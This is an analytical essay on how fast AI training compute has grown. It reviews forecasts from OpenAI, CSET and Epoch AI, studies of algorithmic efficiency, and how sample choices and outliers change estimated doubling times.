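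Garfinkel also pointed out that OpenAI's data cover only the projects with the most resources. Those are the right data if progress depends on what the single richest team can do, but they are of very little use if it depends on how much compute a typical talented researcher has. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a good example of the second possibility. Training it took a few weeks on 16 of Google's AI chips and probably cost tens of thousands of dollars.

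### When the trend line passes the Apollo programme

The AlphaFold figures come from Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that borrows the title of OpenAI's post. They repeated Carey's exercise with newer prices. Renting Google's chips cost about $450 per petaflop/s-day if the chips ran at top speed throughout, which flatters the trend, since real chips never do. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or $1.65 million at that price. By the end of 2021 the trend line called for a model about 300 times larger, at more than $450 million. After that it passed some famous projects in quick succession:

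| Comparison | Cost | Date the trend line reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, scaled to today's economy | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | a year's output | June 2026 |

The Apollo figure looks too high. Lohn and Musser put the programme's cost at 2.2 percent of GDP a year, but according to the budget figures Carey cites, NASA's entire budget was only about 0.55 percent of GDP in 1966. Using the lower share would make the date about seven months earlier.

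Cheaper chips would have made little difference. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, a single training run would first cost more than US GDP in November 2026 instead of June 2026. If it doubled every two years, the date would be May 2027.

Lohn and Musser added that the supply of chips would limit growth, and that money alone could not fix this. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips a year were going into data centres, which was probably an overestimate. By December 2025, staying on the trend line would require all 35 million to work on one model for three years. Ten times as many chips would extend the trend by one more year. They also worried about communication between chips, because a large model has to be split across many processors that constantly exchange results, and some experts doubted that developers could split the work across many more.

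They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not broken already. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted for its release date.

### How the forecasts turned out

Brockman had made the boldest forecast. In June 2018, two weeks before Carey's essay appeared, he told two subcommittees of the U.S. House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the 3.5-month doubling to continue for another five years on proven hardware. He compared the growth so far to a phone battery's life rising from one day to 800 years, and said that in five more years it would reach 100 million years. That further 125,000-fold increase is close to what doubling every 3.5 months for five years produces, so he did mean the full rate. He was more careful in his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, where he expected the trend to continue but set no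 end date, and claimed only that current methods allowed "substantial increases in compute each year" for at least five years.

The spoken forecast failed badly. AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and five more years of growth at OpenAI's rate would have brought that to about 3 × 10²⁸ by late 2022. GPT-4 came out a few months later. Even if training it took several times the 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI uses as a cutoff, the forecast was hundreds of times too high. GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate of any model so far, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Our World in Data, which is about a thirtieth of what the trend implied for four years earlier.

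The growth stalled almost as soon as OpenAI measured it. GPT-3 came more than two and a half years after AlphaGo Zero but used only about twice as much compute, when the trend implied several hundred times as much.

Starting from AlphaGo Zero makes Brockman's forecast harder to meet, because that system was far above the general trend. Lohn and Musser's line, traced back to October 2017, gives about 35 petaflop/s-days, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 1,860. On their line, a frontier model in March 2023 would have needed about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and GPT-6 Astra arrived nearly four years late instead of more than five. The forecast is still wrong, but by a factor closer to 100 than to 1,000.

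Errors in the estimates for the newest models would not put them back on the trend either. Epoch AI grades its estimates from "confident" (within a factor of 3) to "speculative" (within a factor of 31), according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. If the figure for GPT-6 Astra were speculative and 31 times too low, the model would only just match the level that the trend implied for 2022. However, about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so a larger training run may well exist.

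Carey was therefore right that the trend could not last, and right to dispute Brockman's five years. But the trend ended before developers reached his ceilings. At Lohn and Musser's price, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $50 million, so the largest runs cost far less than $20 billion when they fell behind the trend. GPT-6 Astra would have cost about $5 billion at the same price, and chips have improved since. Carey had called his ceilings upper bounds and warned that growth might stop sooner, for instance if AI proved less useful than investors hoped. The record does not show whether developers were unwilling to pay, could not get the chips or could not make so many of them work together.

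Coordinating chips turned out to be less of a barrier than Lohn and Musser feared. In 2021 Nvidia and Microsoft used 4,480 graphics chips for Megatron-Turing, one of the largest language models of its time. OpenAI used more than 100,000 for GPT-6 Astra, according to the company's account in Axios. Lohn and Musser had thought of a $2 billion training run on 83,000 chips as a project for a nation-state, and had expected developers to rely more on efficient methods and specialised applications than on ever larger runs.

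Carey did not foresee how much private companies would spend on computing in total. He treated the research budget of Amazon or Google as the limit, and in 2018 OpenAI was a nonprofit with a tiny fraction of either budget. Brockman testified in a 2026 court case that OpenAI's computing costs were about $30 million in 2017 and that he expected them to reach $50 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026) also reports a target of roughly $600 billion through 2030. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), which cites the company's filing to go public. OpenAI's target and Anthropic's plan are each more than twice what Carey thought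 the US government could put into one experiment.

These budgets cover several years and include the cost of running models for customers, not just one experiment. Even research spending covers much more than a final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with $9 billion projected for 2025. Apart from the final run, most of that money goes to experiments and models that users never see. Amodei and Hernandez anticipated part of this in 2018, when they noted that companies already used most of their neural-network compute to serve users, and so could afford larger fleets of chips for training.

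Even this spending grew too slowly to sustain the 2018 trend. An increase from $30 million to $50 billion in nine years is a tenfold rise every 2.8 years, but by Carey's corrected figures the trend required a tenfold rise every 1.05 to 1.28 years.

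## Less compute for the same image recognition, from 2020

Better methods can also reduce the compute needed to reach the same result, but OpenAI's 2018 chart could not show this. A network that matched AlexNet with a tenth of its compute would have looked like a smaller project on the chart, or might have been left out.

Researchers measure such savings by holding performance fixed and recording how the compute needed to reach it falls. OpenAI compares this to sorting, where the length of the list sets the difficulty. For neural networks, a score on a fixed test sets it instead. Only the compute changes, so researchers don't have to define what it would mean for performance to double.

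### Retraining networks to AlexNet's accuracy

Danny Hernandez, who had co-written the 2018 post, and his OpenAI colleague Tom Brown applied the method to ImageNet in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Their target was to match AlexNet, which had the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1 percent of test images. They trained open-source versions of later networks from scratch, with few changes, and counted how many passes through the 1.28 million training images each one needed to reach the target. For EfficientNet, which proved the most efficient, they used its developers' figures.

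| Network | Passes needed | Multiply-add pairs per image (billions) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 12 | 7.98 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 3.86 | 2.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

The headline figure follows from the first and last rows:

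$$\frac{90 \times 0.77}{4 \times 0.39} \approx 44$$

The paper's appendix mislabels the unit of its compute totals, so they all look 86 times too large, but the error doesn't affect the ratio between them.

A 44-fold fall is about 5.5 halvings. Over the seven years from 2012 to 2019, that is one halving every 15.4 months, close to the published figure of 16. Elsewhere the paper gives the period as six years, which would make it one every 13 months. The published figure probably comes from a curve fitted to the six networks that successively held the efficiency record. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes a 2020 report in which the forecaster Ajeya Cotra described it that way.

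The comparison with Moore's law also holds up if the term refers to the price of computation halving every two years, which is how OpenAI defines it in a footnote, and not to the number of transistors. Over seven years, that rate gives a 2^3.5-fold improvement, or about 11-fold. The rate is realistic, since *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that the price-performance of graphics chips used for machine learning doubled about every two years.

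The 44-fold figure depends partly on training length, the training schedule and network size. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Many of the later networks at first hit the target at exactly pass 31, just after the standard training schedule cut the size of each adjustment tenfold. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing final accuracy. ResNet-50 is larger than necessary for such a modest target, and shrinking it improved its efficiency 2.1-fold.

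Other choices have the opposite effect. The open-source AlexNet started training from better initial values than the original, and nobody had designed the later networks to reach a low target quickly. The count also leaves out the compute used to develop a network. An automated search produced much of EfficientNet's design, but Hernandez and Brown counted only the final training run, whereas the 2018 figure for Neural Architecture Search covered the whole search.

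### Faster rates in translation and games

| Task | Target | Gain | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | ResNet-50 | 10-fold | 4 years | 17 months |
| Translation | Seq2Seq | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
| Translation | GNMT, Google's system | 9-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | 8-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2, a video game | OpenAI Five | 5-fold | 2 months | 25 days |

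Most of the spread comes from the length of the period and from who did the work. In Go and Dota 2, a research group each time repeated its own recent project, and first attempts usually leave much room for improvement. OpenAI Five had trained for ten months while the game's publisher changed its balance about every two weeks. The rerun trained from scratch on the final version, so it never had to adapt to those changes. A halving time of 25 days, sustained for a year, would mean a 25,000-fold gain, which nobody expected. Hernandez and Brown warn that these two results belong to "a different regime" from the others.

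The translation figures cover one big invention, the transformer, and end when it was introduced. The image recognition figures span seven years, with periods of slow progress as well as jumps.

The 61-fold figure is based on 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for Seq2Seq, a number attributed to the 2018 post, but the two estimates in that post come to only 7 or 8 × 10¹⁸. The larger number would fit the five networks combined for Seq2Seq's best score, and the comparison is fair if the transformer had to match that score. With the post's estimates, the gain would be 11- or 12-fold and the halving time about ten months.

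More measurements might have shown which rate is typical. OpenAI promised to track efficiency records publicly and invited researchers to submit them. But in January 2025, a software directory listed its *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020) as last changed on 1 June 2020.

### Multiplying the two trends

Hernandez and Brown also combined their result with the 2018 estimate that compute for the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold. By 2018, the best network needed 25 times less compute than AlexNet (the 44-fold gain came a year later). Multiplying the two figures gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute between 2012 and 2018. On a logarithmic scale, training compute accounts for 80 percent of that rise and efficiency for 20 percent. If training compute doubles every 3.4 months and efficiency every 16 months, effective compute doubles every 2.8 months.

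Effective compute here means how much more compute someone would have needed to reach 2018's abilities by enlarging the methods of 2012, with more data and some tuning but no new ideas. Nobody has run that experiment. The estimate multiplies 25, which comes from small image-recognition networks, by 300,000, which comes from AlphaGo Zero. The product is right only if methods for Go improved about as much as methods for recognising photographs.

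Hernandez and Brown called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest. They thought 25 was probably too low, because the first system with a new ability often saves far more compute than any later refinement. For example, DQN was a 2013 program that learned simple video games. Enlarging it until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. No one tried this, so no measurement includes that saving.

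### An estimate from published results

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, trained no networks. They collected published ImageNet results for about a hundred models and fitted an equation that predicts a model's accuracy from its year, its training compute and its number of training images. Leaving out a constant, the part of the equation for compute is

$$a \times (\text{year} - 2012) + b \times \ln(\text{training compute})$$

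The fit gave a = 0.159 and b = 0.154. Each passing year therefore adds 0.159 to the total, and doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. The time in which better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute is

$$T = 12 \times \frac{0.154 \times \ln 2}{0.159} \approx 8.1 \text{ months}$$

The published figure, 8.95 months, is an average over many refits, each on a random resample of the models. The 95 percent interval runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months.

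The equation in effect compares models from different years as if they had used the same compute and data, and attributes the remaining improvement to algorithms. Like Moore's factor for cleverness, that remainder includes the effects of anything else that changed over time. Retraining is more direct, but it covers few networks and tests them all at one low target. Some methods work well only at large scale. Erdil and Besiroglu mention an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who scaled a modern image transformer down to the compute of a 1989 network and found that it performed poorly. Published results, by contrast, show each method at a scale its designers chose.

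The difference between halving times of nine and 16 months compounds into a large gap. Over seven years, a halving time of 8.95 months gives a 670-fold gain, compared with the 44-fold gain found by retraining. The ends of the interval around the 8.95-month estimate correspond to gains of 10-fold and 13-million-fold over the same period, and the slow end is slightly slower than Moore's law. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of the paper, correctly calls the two results consistent, but the interval is so wide that very different results would also be consistent with it.

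Erdil and Besiroglu offer two explanations for the gap, and neither gets very far. They argue that AlexNet's accuracy is too easy a target, because early methods could reach it with a little more compute, whereas today's best scores might be out of their reach at any price. They calculated halving times from their own equation for several targets, this time counting only the network's single best guess:

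| Target accuracy | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60 percent | 7.7 months |
| 70 percent | 7.5 months |
| 80 percent | 6.7 months |
| 84 percent | 5.4 months |
| 88 percent | 0.7 months |

Nearly all of the roughly tenfold variation in halving time comes from the last row, an accuracy beyond what the best models without extra training data had achieved. At AlexNet's accuracy of about 63 percent, the equation still gives a halving time of seven or eight months, not 16, so the easy target can't account for the difference. Hernandez and Brown also found almost the same rate for ResNet-50's accuracy as for AlexNet's, though they described that check as shallow.

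The imprecision of the statistical estimate seems enough to explain the difference. The other explanation, that retrained networks benefit from better software libraries and so hide some of the progress, is weaker because both papers mainly count operations, and a faster library performs the same operations in less time. The statistical estimate also excludes networks designed by automated search, a rule that would remove EfficientNet, the last point on the earlier trend.

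Their estimate of how much each factor contributed is probably more useful than the halving time. To explain the improvement from one model to another, they changed the year, the compute and the data one at a time, in every possible order, and averaged each one's contribution. Algorithms accounted for between 25 and 71 percent of the gain, depending on the pair of models. Epoch AI summarizes the split as roughly 45 percent compute, 45 percent algorithms and 10 percent data. Algorithms accounted for a larger share in the early years.

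### Catching up and moving the frontier

The halving time for the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy measures how quickly the field becomes more efficient at repeating a result it has already achieved. Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, distinguishes this catch-up progress from frontier progress, which is how quickly better algorithms raise the best performance achievable with a given supply of compute. Catch-up progress can be measured from dates, scores and compute estimates alone, but measuring frontier progress depends on how old methods would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave them.

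VGG-11 moved the frontier by ending up more accurate than AlexNet, but it needed 38 percent more compute to reach AlexNet's level, so it was a step backwards by the fixed-performance measure. MobileNet and ShuffleNet, families of small networks designed for mobile devices, set three of the five efficiency records after AlexNet.

The same improvement often makes an old result cheaper and gives a better result for the same budget. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. Training a network to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because of both cheaper hardware and better methods. But the performance effect shrinks as accuracy on a test nears its maximum. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so training them can keep getting cheaper for decades without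 the programs getting noticeably better.

Catching up can also be easier than leading. Scher points out that once one developer has shown that something is possible, others know it is worth trying and can use the first model to produce training data for smaller ones. But frontier progress isn't always slower, because the measurement leaves out the compute savings that first make a new ability possible.

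The choice of task matters as much as the choice of target. Hernandez and Brown measured only tasks that had attracted heavy investment and where researchers agreed that progress had been large. Such tasks are not typical. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a survey across computer science in which about half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all.

Cotra used the 16-month figure in her 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the economy, but she worried that progress would be slower for an ability that no system yet had. Large groups of researchers could work directly on ImageNet scores, but nobody could work directly on such an ability. She therefore lowered the rate of improvement from the 68 percent a year that 16 months implies to about 30 percent. According to Astral Codex Ten, the actual rate was about 200 percent, or threefold a year, and this was the main reason her forecast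 date was too late. The threefold figure is an estimate for language models, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* now gives a guess closer to tenfold. Her adjustment went the wrong way for language models, but researchers have put enormous effort into language, so her argument may still hold for abilities that nobody has learned to test.

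## How the choice of systems changes the doubling time, from 2021

In April 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer systems to OpenAI's 2018 chart and found that growth had almost stopped. By his count in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021), the compute of the largest training run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once in the next three years. Sevilla and colleagues, summarizing his result, write that GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. By OpenAI's own figures, it used nearly twice as much. A run on the old trend line would have needed about 100 times GPT-3's compute and, by Lyzhov's estimate, would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

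Lyzhov's estimates were fragile, as the discussion under his post shows. He calculated 2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Someone else had earlier estimated 2.4 × 10²⁴, which would have kept the trend roughly on track. The earlier estimate was based on 600 agents training for 14 days each, while Lyzhov counted 12 agents training for 44 days. A commenter then lowered Lyzhov's figure to 6 × 10²², because Lyzhov had confused Google's chips with the circuit boards that carry them. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 40. The correction supports Lyzhov's conclusion that growth had stalled, since it lowers AlphaStar's total further, but the higher estimate would have contradicted it.

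### Three eras

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems from 1952 to 2022, about eight times as many as OpenAI had in 2018. Each had to learn from data, report experiments and improve on earlier results. It also had to be important in some way, for instance by having more than 1,000 citations. For systems from 2020 onwards, which had not had time to collect citations, the choice was subjective. They dropped a few systems with unusually little compute, often from new fields such as poker, and fitted three trends:

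| Period | Systems | Number | Doubling time | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | all | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022 | regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022 | large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The intervals come from 1,000 refits on random resamples of the systems. Each refit also multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between a half and two, to allow for errors in the estimates.

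The paper gives three different doubling times for the early period: 20 months in the abstract, 21.3 in the main table and 18 in the conclusion. The 20 could be rounded from another fit, which runs to 2011 and gives 19.6 months, but 18 doesn't appear in any of the tables. With only 19 systems, the differences mean little. All three figures and the 24 months of Moore's law lie inside the interval.

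The choice of start date for the fast period matters even less. Compute for regular-scale systems doubled every 5.6 months counting from 2010 and every 5.7 months counting from 2012, the year of AlexNet.

The large-scale trend is the paper's new idea. Sevilla and colleagues argue that from late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo, a few rich companies trained systems with far more compute than the existing trend implied. Compute for these systems then grew more slowly than compute for ordinary ones.

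### Reconciling 3.4 months with more than two years

Sevilla and colleagues refitted their own data over the period OpenAI had covered to find out why their result differed from OpenAI's. The 31 systems in their data from AlexNet to AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, with an interval from 2.8 to 6.2. This is close to OpenAI's 3.4 months, so the results had differed because they covered different periods, not because OpenAI had only 15 systems.

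| Systems | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 months | 4.5 months | 5.7 months |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 months | 4.2 months | 5.7 months |
| Large-scale (from September 2015) | 3.0 months | 8.7 months | 10.7 months |

They offer two readings. Either a single trend slowed a little after 2017, or large-scale systems split off in late 2015 while the regular trend continued, in which case OpenAI had mixed the two groups. They prefer the second reading because a single trend failed to predict what happened after 2017 and the largest projects seemed to have had exceptional budgets.

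In every row of the table, growth over the whole period is slower than growth in either part, which neither reading explains. This can happen because the two fitted lines don't meet. For all systems, the first line reaches 10²¹ FLOP in December 2017, and the second starts there at 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. For large-scale systems, the drop is about thirtyfold. These gaps appear because the earlier lines end too high, not because compute really fell that much at the end of 2017. A few enormous systems in 2017 are enough to raise the ends of those lines.

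### What one outlier does to a trend

Suppose that a field produces one system a year for nine years, numbered 0 to 8, and that compute grows tenfold every two years. The logarithm of compute then rises by 0.5 a year, which is a doubling time of 7.2 months. Now suppose that the system in year 4 uses 100 times as much compute as the trend implies, so that its logarithm is too high by 2. Raising one point by an amount d changes the slope of the fitted line by

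$$\Delta b = \frac{(t_i - \bar{t}) \times d}{\sum (t - \bar{t})^2}$$

If an analyst fits years 0 to 4, the outlier comes at the end, two years after the average date. The denominator is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10, so the outlier raises the slope by 2 × 2 / 10, or 0.4. If the analyst starts in year 4 instead, the outlier comes two years before the average date and lowers the slope by 0.4.

| Years fitted | Place of the outlier | Slope | Growth per year | Doubling time |
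|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | last | 0.9 | 7.9-fold | 4.0 months |
| 4 to 8 | first | 0.1 | 1.3-fold | 36 months |
| 0 to 8 | middle | 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 7.2 months |

One analyst finds explosive growth and the other finds stagnation, although both use the same steady trend and the same unusual system. In the long series, the unusual system is exactly in the middle, so it has no effect on the slope.

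This is roughly what happened with AlphaGo Zero, which was near the end of OpenAI's series and at the start of Lyzhov's comparison. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* measured the effect on real data, using systems that were among the ten largest when they came out. From 2010 to May 2024, training compute grew 5.3-fold a year, with or without AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master. From 2018 onward, it grew 3.3-fold a year with them and 4.2-fold without them, which correspond to doubling times of 7.0 and 5.8 months. Lyzhov had therefore noticed a real change, since growth slowed around 2018 even without the two AlphaGo systems, but it did not stop. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep learning used little of the computing power available, so developers could expand quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters.

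Epoch AI left the two systems out because it considered them atypical of modern machine learning. Most of their compute went into playing games to generate training data. AlphaGo Zero is no longer an outlier in Epoch AI's list of notable models, which now gives it 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/250 of OpenAI's estimate. The new figure may exclude the compute used to play the games, but no entry in Epoch AI's *Changelog* explains it.

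With the new figure, GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. The stall now starts with Google's translation system, from September 2016, which is the largest run in the list up to 2017. For almost three years, no later system exceeded its compute by more than a third. Between September 2019 and May 2020, the record rose about 36-fold. This stall depends on the compute figure for the translation system, which OpenAI could estimate only to within a factor of about three.

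### Whether large-scale systems are a separate group

If a couple of outliers can produce both the fast growth and the stall, a separate large-scale trend may not be necessary. Sevilla and colleagues admit that they first picked out the large-scale systems by eye. Afterwards they looked for a rule that reproduced their choice, and settled on systems at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average of others published within about two years, on a logarithmic scale. (The standard deviation measures how widely the systems scatter around their average.)

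They tested the rule by lowering the threshold:

| Threshold | Large-scale systems, 2016 to 2022 | Doubling time, large-scale | Doubling time, regular-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 of 83 | 10.3 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.60 | 26 of 83 | 10.7 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.54 | 32 of 83 | 11.6 months | 6.7 months |

The doubling times barely change, so the exact position of the boundary matters little to them. But the test can't show that a boundary exists. If all the systems belonged to one population, with the logarithms of their compute following a bell curve, 22 percent would still lie above a threshold of 0.76, close to the 24 percent in the data. Above a threshold of 0.54, the share is 39 percent, compared with an expected 29 percent. There may therefore be some bunching among the larger systems, but 83 systems is a small sample for judging this.

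The two trends also can't both continue. At the start of 2016, the fitted line for large-scale systems was about 1,300 times above the line for regular ones, but by early 2022 it was only 30 times above. At those rates, the regular systems would overtake the large ones around 2027. The large systems therefore look more like a group of unusually expensive projects that everyone else gradually catches up with than a permanent second trend.

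The argument from budgets is also mixed. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough costs of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. Each sum was large for its time but smaller than the one before. Sevilla and colleagues wrote that they were not confident in the distinction, and Epoch AI, which took over and extended their dataset, later dropped it. Epoch AI instead counted the ten largest models at any time, a rule that is less sensitive to outliers and to the number of small models in the dataset. On the same data, from 2010 to May 2024, the old rule gives growth of 3.7-fold a year (doubling every 6.4 months) and the new one 5.3-fold (every 5.0 months).

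### The current growth rates

Epoch AI's headline figure for notable models is 4.4-fold growth a year since 2010, or a doubling time of 5.6 months. The results table on the same page gives 4.7-fold, based on a fit to 428 models, the newest from September 2025. The 90 percent interval runs from 4.3 to 5.2, so both figures are compatible with the data.

In November 2026, Epoch AI put growth for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, a doubling time of 5.2 months. This estimate uses models that were among the five largest. Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold, or doubling times of 4.6 to 6.0 months.

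The agreement between the two headline rates is partly a matter of which periods and systems they cover. Other choices from the 2024 analysis give a wider range:

| Systems | Period | Growth per year | 90 percent interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1-fold | 3.7 to 4.6 | 5.9 months |
| Notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4-fold | 1.5 to 11.8 | 5.6 months |
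| Ten largest models | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9-fold | 5.9 to 8.0 | 4.3 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5-fold | 7.4 to 12.2 | 3.7 months |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0-fold | 3.1 to 7.3 | 5.2 months |

The computing used to train notable language models grew almost as fast as that of the systems on OpenAI's 2018 chart, and for seven years instead of five. Epoch AI attributes this to language models catching up with the largest image and game-playing systems, compared with which they were small in 2017. They reached the frontier around 2020, with GPT-3, and after that the largest of them could grow only as fast as the frontier. Counting only language models from 2017 therefore still gives a doubling time under four months.

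Short periods give very little information about the doubling time. Over the 27 months from February 2022, the interval for notable models runs from 3.4 to 20 months, and a doubling time of 20 months is only slightly faster than Moore's law.

### Records, the top five and notable models

A series of records tracks the largest training run to date. It is the right series for estimating when the first model will reach a given size, but it contains few systems, so a single project can distort it. Sevilla and colleagues found seven record-setters between 2016 and 2022, with a doubling time of 8.5 months (interval 2.3 to 19.3). When they removed AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the number of record-setters rose to nine, because some models smaller than those two now counted as records. The doubling time fell to 7.5 months, and the points lay much closer to the trend line.

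The doubling time is just as sensitive to which recent record is used as the endpoint. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, by Epoch AI's estimates, or one doubling every 5.8 months. Extending the comparison to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, using Our World in Data's estimate, lengthens the doubling time to 6.5 months.

The growth rate of the five or ten largest models measures how fast a developer has to expand to stay among the leaders. The number of models included makes little difference. Epoch AI found growth between 5.2- and 5.4-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024 for every cutoff from the top five to the top 20. One unusually large project takes only one of the places, whereas in a series of records it can exclude other models. The top-five rate can also exceed the growth rate of the record. GPT-3 used nearly three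 times as much compute as any earlier language model in Epoch AI's list, so the models behind it had to grow more to reach its level.

The list of notable models covers influential research in general, including work by universities with small budgets. In May 2024 the list gained GPT-4o, at an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a week later Octo-Base, a robotics model from several universities and DeepMind, at 5.8 × 10²⁰. GPT-4o used about 65,000 times as much compute. A growth rate for notable models describes the middle of this wide range and is a poor guide to how fast compute is changing at either end.

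The kinds of models that get onto the list also change with time. Older models can qualify through citations, which new models have had little time to collect. Epoch AI also counts a model as notable if it cost more than a million dollars to develop, so expensive new models can qualify before anyone has cited them. Sevilla and colleagues thought that a sample tilted towards large recent systems would make the doubling time too long. As in the outlier example, however, such a sample should usually make the doubling time too short, because large systems at the end of a series steepen the line.

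### Undisclosed compute since 2023

All of these samples require knowing how much compute each model used, which is now guesswork for the leading models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes, parameter counts (how many adjustable connections a model has) or training times for several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of the 2026 AI Index. The average score on a transparency index for AI developers fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists compute as one of the major gaps.

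Some models are missing from the data. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable new models it knew of from 2023. Models that a company keeps to itself never enter the dataset. The top five are unaffected if the missing models are mostly small, but if one of the five largest is missing, the sixth-largest takes its place and recent growth looks slower than it was.

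Epoch AI estimates the compute of other models from whatever evidence it can find. For models about which almost nothing is public, its *Estimation* adds a third method to the two that OpenAI used in 2018. Researchers fit a curve relating compute to test scores for models with known compute, then read off the compute that would normally produce the scores of a model whose compute is unknown. The curve attributes any gain from better training methods to compute. Epoch AI reduces this problem by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency, and it advises leaving these estimates out of any study of how compute affects test scores.

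GPT-4 shows how uncertain such estimates can be. Epoch AI puts it at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on second-hand reports, and labels the figure speculative, meaning within a factor of 31. Growth since GPT-3, almost three years earlier, would be 1.3-fold a year at the low end of that range and 15-fold at the high end. In 2024 Epoch AI checked its growth rate by projecting forward from GPT-3 and comparing the result with its estimates for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Projections using growth of four- to fivefold a year came within a factor of two of both estimates, but the estimates are so uncertain that this is only weak support for the growth rate.

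Independent errors in the estimates mostly cancel out across many models, but a mistake that affects all the recent ones does not. Epoch AI's fit for notable models assumes there is no such shared error. Suppose that models are spread evenly over 2020 to 2025, that the fitted growth is fivefold a year, and that every estimate from 2023 onwards is three times too low. The true growth rate would then be about 6.6-fold a year. If those estimates were three times too high, it would be about 3.8-fold. Both rates are outside the published interval of four- to sixfold, which accounts for the scatter of the points but not for a shared error.

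Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training run would have exceeded 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the time GPT-6 Astra, the newest record, came out fourteen months later. Our World in Data's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is less than a third of that, and less than twice Grok 4's total. Growth in the largest runs may have slowed again, as it did after 2017, or the estimates may be wrong or incomplete.

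## Better chips and bigger budgets as shares of the growth, from 2022

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. When Carey asked in 2018 how long such growth could last, he had only rough figures for how fast computation was getting cheaper. Researchers have since measured the price-performance of chips and the cost of training runs, so we can now say how much of the growth came from better chips and how much from bigger budgets.

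### What a dollar of hardware buys

*Trends in GPU price-performance* (Epoch AI, 2022), by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, compared the speed and price of 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. That is slightly slower than the two-year doubling of Moore's law, which falls outside the interval.

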